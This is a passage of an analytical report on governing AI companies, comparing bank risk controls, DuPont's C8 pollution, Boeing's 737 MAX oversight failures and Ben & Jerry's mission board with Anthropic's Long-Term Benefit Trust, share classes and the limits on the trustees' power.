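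Large shareholdings did not make bank chief executives careful either. Stulz reports that James Cayne of Bear Stearns held $1.06 billion of his company's stock and options, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $912 million. Both firms collapsed. Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found in US data that banks whose chief executives owned more stock did worse. They conclude that these executives probably took risks they believed were good for shareholders as well as for themselves. The head of an AI company could make the same sincere mistake about a model.

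Safer funding and limits on their activities seem to have protected banks better than the make-up of their boards did. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks did better if they had more capital, more deposits and less short-term borrowing. Banks also did better in countries that restricted their activities, although stronger regulation in general made no consistent difference.

### Risk officers with authority

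After the crisis, policymakers commonly advised banks to "put risk high on the agenda" by giving it a place in their governance, as Aebi (2012) notes. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether such arrangements had helped. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and scored each one on six points:

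- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Their main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% across the sample. A sizeable rise in a bank's score (one standard deviation) went with an average fall that was 5% to 13% smaller the following year. For an average bank, that would mean a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. The link between high scores and owning fewer risky mortgage securities faded once the researchers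 accounted more fully for bank size.

Having a chief risk officer was not enough. The share of the banks with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, when the crisis was at its worst. But over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. In 69% of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in finance.

Cautious banks may simply have both appointed powerful risk officers and taken fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. But the researchers used several statistical methods to separate the effect of controls from a bank's appetite for risk, and concluded that changes in appetite could not explain the whole result.

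These findings support giving an AI company's head of safety high rank, good pay and a well-informed committee to report to. But they concern losses to investors, who ultimately benefited when someone restrained the traders. They don't show whether a risk officer would prevail if shareholders stood to gain from putting the public at risk.

### DuPont and C8

Shareholders of the chemical company DuPont may have been in that position. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. Its West Virginia plant released the chemical into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. A panel of scientists later linked C8 to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company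 knew.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist knew that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew the chemical did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers exposed to C8 while pregnant, and two were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers away from C8 but did not tell the authorities or people living nearby. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains, and tests found C8 in it.

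The heads of DuPont's nine business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, converting later sums into their value in 1984:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
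| DuPont's profits from using C8 | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of an incinerator to reduce emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 local people | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

The figure for harm is deliberately low, because it leaves out environmental damage and everyone outside the six nearest water districts. Even against that figure, the incinerator would have been cheap for society. It was worth buying for shareholders only if DuPont had more than about a 19% chance of being caught, because 19% of $100 million is roughly what the incinerator cost.

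Polluting was profitable mainly because DuPont paid for it so late. Its penalties and settlements came to more than $1.1 billion, but it paid most of that in 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate used in the calculation, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had expected to pay the whole bill within five years, the bill would have been worth about $720 million, and the incinerator would have been justified at any chance of being caught above 3%.

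Shapira and Zingales argue that executives would have put the chance of being caught below 19%, because DuPont was caught only through a run of unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against it. One of DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that they could come out in court. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the victims' lawyers used $70 million from a settlement to study the health of the community. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

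That last figure understates the overall risk, since DuPont might have been caught in some other way. The calculation also leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would have made polluting less attractive. But it assumes that an incinerator would have spared DuPont every penalty, although the company had already been releasing C8 for 33 years. The exact threshold is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to dismiss the central point that a company could expect to pay for the harm and still profit from causing it.

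Lawsuits were one of three outside pressures that might have stopped DuPont, but they came too late because the victims did not know that the chemical existed. The company helped keep them unaware. When its scientists asked for money to study exposure further in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Regulators depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of that evidence. When tests found C8 above DuPont's own safety limit of one part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. It also hired former officials to deal with the regulators.

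Concern for reputation did not work either. By the time C8 was in the news, the people responsible for the 1980s decisions had died, retired or escaped mention. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear of a bad reputation deters companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, scattered and probabilistic.

DuPont was well governed by ordinary standards, and its board was widely admired. All its directors except those on the pay committee belonged to an incentive plan tied to earnings, and many of the outside directors were former executives or represented large shareholders. In a 2017 draft, Shapira and Zingales ruled out ignorance and bad governance as explanations for the company's decisions.

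An independent director also can't object to a decision that never reaches the board. The 1984 meeting was for the heads of business units. The memo recording it left out key facts and reported a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not show senior managers consciously deciding to hurt anyone, but managers were unsure how dangerous C8 was and chose not to find out.

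### The duty of oversight

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about their company's most serious legal and safety problems. This duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. It is usually called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 decision about a healthcare company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors.

Stockholders can win a *Caremark* claim by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting such problems to the board, or that the board had a system but knowingly ignored its warnings. Either way, they must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and carelessness is not enough. William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, called this possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a stockholder to win on.

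For years courts dismissed almost all of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave stockholders more hope. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had known of positive listeria tests, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report such results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations, but the court replied that this did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor safety, the most important issue for a company that made only ice cream.

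An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they had no system for hearing about dangerous models. But stockholders would have trouble winning if the company had broken no law. In a 2022 case about a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, two board committees shared responsibility for security, and neither had reported to the full board about it for more than two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but dismissed the case, partly because the company had not broken any law. If no law forbids releasing a risky model, a court may treat the release as an ordinary business risk.

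Oversight claims also depend on stockholders getting internal documents before they sue. Senate Bill 21, the 2025 law that made it easier to protect deals with controlling stockholders, limited stockholders' document requests mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. These records can still show that a board never discussed safety, but they are less likely to show that directors ignored a warning they received by email or phone.

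### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

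Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was the only director who worked for the company. The rest of the board included former senior officials and executives from other industries. Stockholders sued in Delaware, and in September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed their main claim against the directors to proceed. At that stage she had to assume that the stockholders' factual allegations were true, but many of them came from Boeing's own records.

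According to the ruling, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk but focused on finance. The board did not regularly set aside time for safety, and managers decided when to mention it. When they did, they tended to offer reassurance. The board also had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints.

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's directors waited almost four weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay an internal investigation. The second crash came the following month. Delaware judge Morgan Zurn later ruled that stockholders could pursue claims that the board had set up no system to monitor safety and had then ignored the first crash as a warning.

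The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid, so the settlement posed little threat to the directors' own wealth. The money went to Boeing, because the lawsuit was about harm to the company, but it covered only about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the grounding of the MAX had cost. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience of aviation safety or engineering and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

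Unlike DuPont's shareholders, Boeing's lost heavily. A board that cared only about their money would have had good reason to ground the aircraft after the first crash. The directors seem to have failed mainly because they didn't know enough and didn't ask, so taking away the directors' shares would not have fixed the problem.

Creating a board safety committee did not fully fix the problem either. Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in August 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, and Boeing's record might have been worse without the committee. But a few directors who meet several times a year can't easily see what happens on a factory floor.

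### A mandatory AI safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose that states change their corporate law to require an AI safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and other companies. They would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen model the committee on the audit, pay and nominations committees that listed companies already have.

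The proposal would correct the most obvious fault at Boeing and Blue Bell, where no group of directors was responsible for safety. It would also guarantee some technical knowledge on the board, which research on bank risk committees suggests is useful. Fan and Nguyen accept that the committee would cost young companies money, but think the danger justifies the expense. A legal requirement would at least impose the same expense on competing firms.

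But Fan and Nguyen offer no evidence that committees of this kind reduce harm. The best support comes from elsewhere and is indirect. Injury rates fell at companies that had to appoint more independent directors, and banks with strong risk controls had smaller extreme losses. Neither result isolates the effect of a safety committee.

The committee would also have limited power. It would only review and recommend, and the full board would decide, so three experts could warn against a model and be outvoted. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release. Fan and Nguyen don't say who would choose the proposed committee's members or protect them from removal. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates, but it represents start-up investors, who profit from rapid growth.

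Independence would also be hard to define. A researcher at a rival lab could have no ties to management and still have a conflict of interest. If several dozen start-ups each needed three experts with no ties to any AI developer, they might not find enough qualified people.

The committee's purpose is a deeper problem. Fan and Nguyen want it to study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation", and say it would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". A committee with those instructions would have helped at Boeing, where shareholders needed better information, but it might not have helped at DuPont, where well-informed executives could have concluded that polluting was profitable.

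A safety committee could even protect directors who ignore it. A stockholder could no longer claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety, and would have to prove that directors knowingly disregarded the committee's warnings. The committee's minutes might supply that proof, if they were candid. If only Delaware required such committees, companies could avoid the requirement by incorporating in another state, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas.

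A stronger version would let the committee delay a release, give it a budget for outside tests and prevent the chief executive from removing its members. It would also require managers to report certain test results and incidents directly to the committee. DuPont's executives could keep what they knew about C8 from the board partly because nobody was required to report it.

### How closely these industries resemble AI

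The industries differ most in how soon people can see the harm and in how much an outside regulator knows.

| | Outside checks | How harm becomes visible | Did owners lose from the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Capital rules and regular supervision | Losses in money, often within months | Yes, heavily |
| DuPont's C8 | Weak, and dependent on the company's own reports | Illness over decades, hard to trace | Probably not, in expectation |
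| Boeing's 737 MAX | Approval before an aircraft can carry passengers | Crashes, which investigators can usually explain | Yes, heavily |

Banks, like AI companies, can do damage far greater than their owners' investment. But a bank's losses are in money, and supervisors can require it to hold capital against them. Nobody knows how to set a similar requirement for the chance that a model helps somebody make a weapon. An AI company's directors would have to set their own target, whereas independent bank directors who wanted more capital had a figure to aim for.

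Aviation has the strongest outside checks of the three, and they still failed. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the MAX. After the first crash, the regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet let it keep flying while Boeing changed the software. AI companies also do much of their own model testing, usually with less outside scrutiny than an aircraft receives, and mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready.

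Aviation and AI companies face similar pressure to keep up with rivals. But aviation has had a century of accidents to learn from, and investigators can normally find out why an aircraft crashed. Aviation directors can count crashes, near misses and faulty parts, whereas there is no such record for the worst AI disasters.

DuPont is the closest match for cases where a company knows more about its product than outsiders do, because the developer of an unreleased model may be the only organisation that knows what the model can do. It is also the closest match for harms that build up slowly and have many possible causes. For instance, if heavy chatbot use damaged some people's mental health, they might struggle for years to prove it.

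However, AI companies are much easier to watch than DuPont was. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of C8, while millions of people use AI models, and outside researchers test them and publish what they find. This raises the chance that a company will be caught, the factor that mattered most in DuPont's case. Outside scrutiny helps less with models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't test them without the company's permission.

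## Do boards answerable to a foundation or trust put the mission first?

The boards of DuPont, Boeing and the large banks answered to investors, as most boards do. A company can instead let people with no financial stake in it choose some or all of its directors, such as the people who run a charitable foundation that owns the company, or trustees who hold a special share. In the earlier example of a delayed AI model, a director who votes to wait costs investors $20 billion. Investors could vote that director out, unless a trust controls the seat.

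Trustees with no financial stake in the company have one less reason to favour profit, but that doesn't give them a reason to serve the public well. They lose no money if they pick a poor director. They usually choose their own successors, so a group that neglects or misreads the mission may stay in charge for decades.

### Foundations that own companies

Foundations control many Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the company's directors, although public investors also own shares, as Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). The foundation's purposes are to keep the business stable and to fund medical research, diabetes hospitals and humanitarian causes.

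The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and his co-authors have found that foundation-owned companies tend to survive longer than others and borrow less, without being clearly less profitable. This suggests that a company can do well without owners who want to get rich. But foundation-owned companies may survive longer partly because founders often hand over companies that are already successful, and because low debt makes any company less likely to fail.

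The evidence that these companies do more for the public is weaker. Their foundations give away large sums, but that doesn't show the companies avoid harming people while earning the money. If Novo Nordisk found a rare side effect in a profitable drug, a recall would cost its foundation money, just as it would any other large owner.

Fried and Reiter doubt that investors can learn much about AI companies from Novo Nordisk, because its foundation needs the company to make money and so rarely has reason to quarrel with other investors. They say the same of the chocolate maker Hershey, where a charitable trust with about 80% of the votes has a duty to raise money for a school. Bosch and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but no outside investors who might object to it. An AI company that takes investors' money and promises to protect humanity has a much sharper conflict between the two.

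### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

The consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive politics, and Unilever agreed to let it keep a partly independent board. Nine of the 11 seats went to independent directors, who elected their own successors. Only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever filled the other two seats.

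The board was responsible for the company's social mission, its charitable giving and the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board said it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. The two sides often disagreed but kept their disputes private for about twenty years.

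In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the West Bank and other territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. It planned not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, because Israeli law did not let him sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. Unilever objected. The chief executive it had appointed added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the independent directors publicly disowned that sentence.

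At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Avi Zinger, the Israeli licensee of Ben & Jerry's, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's directors had wanted to end those sales, but the settlement removed their power to do so.

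The board sued Unilever the next month. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy from Palestinian almond farmers. The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found that it acted reasonably in rejecting the first groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

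Unilever finished separating its ice cream business in December 2025. Ben & Jerry's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that counted time already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two people on the board, both with ties to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

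CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026) reports that Magnum also accused Mittal of serious misconduct. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen said Magnum was destroying the social mission it claimed to be enhancing. The board had seemed impossible to dismiss, but it was gone within weeks of a change in its bylaws. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the new rules.

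### Fried and Reiter's warning

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people, like the Ben & Jerry's directors, who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer only to themselves. Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little to stop profit from gradually taking priority over the mission, because the company needs investors' money and employees who own shares want the price to rise.

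Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Nobody can easily measure the benefit to society, so a company can't reward guardians for producing it, and investors can't dismiss them for getting it wrong. In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter name after Ben & Jerry's, guardians harm investors and set back their own mission. They count OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 as a second example. They expect few other companies to adopt such a structure.

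The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. The company lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the July 2021 announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But the boycott probably caused only part of the loss, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, as rising commodity prices cut into its expected profits.

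Fried and Reiter's claim that the directors set back their own cause is better supported, but it could also teach the opposite lesson. The directors failed because they couldn't stop Unilever from giving the rights away, which suggests that they had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an earlier law review article, blames "an unchecked parent corporation" with different motives from its subsidiary's. On that view, a company that wants to protect its mission should give guardians stronger rights, because limited powers let them start fights they can't win.

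It is also unclear whether the boycott was part of the mission. Fried and Reiter say it was not, because the 2000 agreements dealt with matters such as sustainability and farming and described the mission as nonpartisan. But the company's articles also included the aim of eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", which directors could interpret much more broadly. A mission to benefit humanity is even more open to interpretation, since two trustees could both take it seriously and still disagree about whether releasing a powerful model helps or harms people.

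The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses, but it doesn't name the dispute. It also covers only three companies, the third being Anthropic, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for two decades without a public crisis. Three cases are too few to establish how often guardians fail, though they do show that failures can be expensive.

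Fried and Reiter also point out that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, even wise ones, rivals can pursue the profitable projects that those companies abandon. A trust could then sacrifice investors' money without making the public much safer.

### Anthropic's reasons for creating a trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, after the Ben & Jerry's dispute became public and before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anthropic explained that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs and benefits of their dealings, but the general public can't. It expects a board that answers only to stockholders to serve outsiders less well the more the company's decisions affect them.

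Since outsiders can't hold a PBC's directors to account, Anthropic wanted the trust to provide some accountability by acting as "a different kind of stockholder". It expected the trustees to concentrate on rare decisions with very large consequences and not interfere with everyday business. For example, they would make sure the company's leaders had reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

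Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. As the company raised money, the number of directors the trust could choose grew in stages, from one of five to four of seven. The gradual increase gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes in the design.

The case for the trust is strongest where investors' interests conflict with the public's. In the earlier example, a delay would hurt outside investors but not the trustees. The trust also avoids a weakness of OpenAI's foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value. The trust's share pays nothing, however successful Anthropic becomes.

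### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of common stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, kept this structure and added a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
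| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

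Ordinary investors therefore have very little say. The prospectus warns that Class A holders generally can't affect the result of a stockholder vote. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree, in which case their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Their share of the votes is far larger, and new share sales can't dilute it. Their Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain members of their company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

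The plan for extra votes was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. That could help the mission, because without the founders' share of the votes, an investor who wanted faster releases could try to win the three seats the trust doesn't control, then press the other directors to give way. But this protection depends on the judgment of the founders, who have a great deal at stake.

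At $74 a share, the middle of the November range, each founder's 240 million shares would be worth about $17.8 billion. A delay that cut Anthropic's value by 4% would cost each founder about $710 million. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so only about $140 million of that loss would come from money they intend to keep. The pledge greatly reduces the personal conflict, although founders may still want more to give to causes they care about. Chief executive Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, Rijo reports.

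### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts published before the prospectus disagreed about whether anyone could overrule the trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions allowed large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" because investors could use it to dismiss the trustees and probably the directors the trustees had chosen.

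Anthropic did not announce what majority an amendment would require. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, there were two routes to amendment before November 2025. One required 75% of certain voting shares, not counting non-voting preferred shares. The other involved majorities of the founders' and preferred stock.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted shortly before it filed the prospectus. It contained no clause that let stockholders override the trust, and turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. The post concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. These accounts can all be right. The certificate may protect the share while the trust agreement lets a supermajority rewrite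 the rules of the trust that holds it.

The prospectus also describes a check that doesn't depend on outside investors. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. If the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote.

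Control of the board can depend on this one seat. Suppose the trust wants to stop a release, but its own four directors support the founders. The trust can replace three of them. If the nominating committee refuses to let it remove the fourth and the employees vote to keep that director, he or she can join the three founder-elected directors and outvote the trust's three new ones four to three.

Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders can't do so alone, which gives the trustees some protection if they have employees' support. But employees who own shares would also lose money from a delay. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, about 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

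It is less clear who can now end the trust. If the supermajority rule still applies after the public offering and counts the founders' share, outside investors can't use it without the founders, because Class A shares carry at most 49.9% of the votes. If the rule still applies but excludes the founders' share, large outside investors could together end the trust. Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic adopted the founders' share, so their description of investors as able to end the trust may no longer be accurate.

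The switch has advantages too. Fried told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them have some power but "can't go too far", which would make a dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely. Fried and Reiter also doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity was really in danger. However, investors in the earlier example stood to lose more from a delay than from the expected disaster. They might sincerely believe that the danger was exaggerated, as people often do when taking a danger seriously would cost them money. The switch can therefore restrain careful trustees as well as reckless ones.

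If the founders leave and their share lapses, Class A investors would presumably fill the three board seats the founders had filled, and the trust would still elect the other four directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees' judgment may therefore matter most many years from now, when other people are trustees.

### The trustees and their directors

In late October 2026, the trust had four members and one empty seat. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

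The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Fried and Reiter understand that the company gives the trust a modest amount for its expenses. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen new members in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, which let the trust drop an ineffective member quickly but also mean that a trustee who annoys the others could soon lose their seat.

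By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still on the trust. Two of the others had left over conflicts with their outside work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January 2026, was also no longer a trustee. This turnover makes it harder for trustees to learn the business, and research on ordinary boards suggests that outsiders do worse when a company is hard to understand.

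Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees became known for work in AI safety, although Anthropic includes that field among the expertise it wants. Their experience is still relevant. Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, and Bernanke ran an institution that had to make unpopular decisions under political pressure. But they will probably need others to tell them whether a safety test is sound.

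Trustees can have conflicts even if they own no shares. Anthropic has put about 5% of the company, worth roughly $59 billion to $66 billion at the November price range, into a Public Benefit Fund, and the founders plan to give away most of their wealth. A trustee who runs a charity could hope that it will receive some of this money. There is no sign that this has influenced anyone, but a ban on grants to trustees' organisations would remove the doubt.

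The trust's independence also depends on the directors it chooses, who, unlike the trustees, may have a financial stake. Fried and Reiter listed the founder Daniela Amodei among the trust's four directors in April 2026, along with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Vas Narasimhan. By October, according to loops, ordinary stockholders were the ones electing Amodei. The trust's directors were then Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and its fourth seat was empty.

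A single empty seat can deprive the trust of its majority. With six directors in office, the trust's three were only half the board. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have prevailed over all three of the trust's directors if the other two had sided with him. The trust could restore its majority by filling its seat. Anthropic's case for the trust depends on that majority, which a long vacancy would weaken.

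### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic and also supply it with computing power. They hold mostly non-voting Class N shares, which they can't use to elect directors or outvote the founders. If either company sells these shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%, according to Rijo.

Amazon's and Google's influence comes more from what Anthropic needs from them. In a funding announcement published by the investor GIC, Anthropic reported agreements for up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip maker Broadcom. It described Amazon's cloud business as its main cloud provider and training partner. Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they gain when customers use the models more.

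Google also competes directly with Anthropic, which makes its interests harder to predict than Amazon's. As an investor and supplier, Google profits if Anthropic grows, but as an AI developer it might welcome a delay to a rival's model. A delay would hurt Amazon as an investor and as a seller of cloud services. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who warns that large technology companies could use their leverage over AI start-ups to advance their own interests at the expense of safety.

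Independent directors can help when Anthropic negotiates with either company, because they have no reason to accept a bad price, but they can't make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers. Trust-appointed directors face the same pressure as the others from the revenue targets in Google's funding agreement. Having several suppliers reduces this pressure, and Anthropic has also arranged to use SpaceX's computers.

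### What the trust has done so far

The trust's clearest public actions are its appointments, such as its choice of Narasimhan in April 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company and choose directors who might stop a decision.

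The trust's direct rights were narrow before the offering. According to Fried and Reiter, the only business decision the trust could veto was a change to the company's stated public benefit. It was entitled only to five days' notice of certain major transactions. This is much less power than OpenAI gives the committee that can halt a release, although the trust's ability to choose most of the board could matter more over time.

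Anthropic has also arranged to consult the trustees on changes to its safety policy and to send them reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before release. This gives them information that most stockholders never see. But the company's staff write the reports, and trustees who read only a summary may not learn which tests the staff left out.

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. If so, they took part in the kind of decision the trust was created for, and the company accepted a limit on sales. This is a fairly weak test of the trust, however, because Anthropic's managers may also have wanted to limit the release. It would be a harder test if managers wanted to release a model and the trustees did not.

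A change to Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026 supports the critics more. The company had promised to pause work on a model it could classify as dangerous. It dropped that promise for cases where a competitor had already released a model that was as good or better, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter quote. By then, the trust had the right to elect most of the directors. The trustees may have agreed with the reasoning, since a pause achieves less if customers can use a rival's equally dangerous model. But investors would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell whether the trustees tested it.

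Anthropic's supporters can reply that a trust may work without any public dispute, because managers who expect the trust's directors to object might drop a risky plan before it reaches the board. But there would also be no public dispute if the trustees never objected to anything. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic has avoided a public breakdown like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, but they can't tell whether this is due to the trust's design, its limited power or the company's youth.

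More openness would make it easier to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on safety, law, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary by the trust. Anthropic plans to publish it every year, which goes beyond what Delaware requires, but the company is still assessing its own progress. The trust could use its commentary to name the decisions it advised on and say whether Anthropic followed the advice.

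If the trustees failed to act, few people could force them to. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its shares for long enough. Members of the public cannot, although the trust exists partly for their benefit. Stockholders are more likely to sue trustees for caring too little about profit than about safety.

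## How has OpenAI's board handled its conflicts since 2023?

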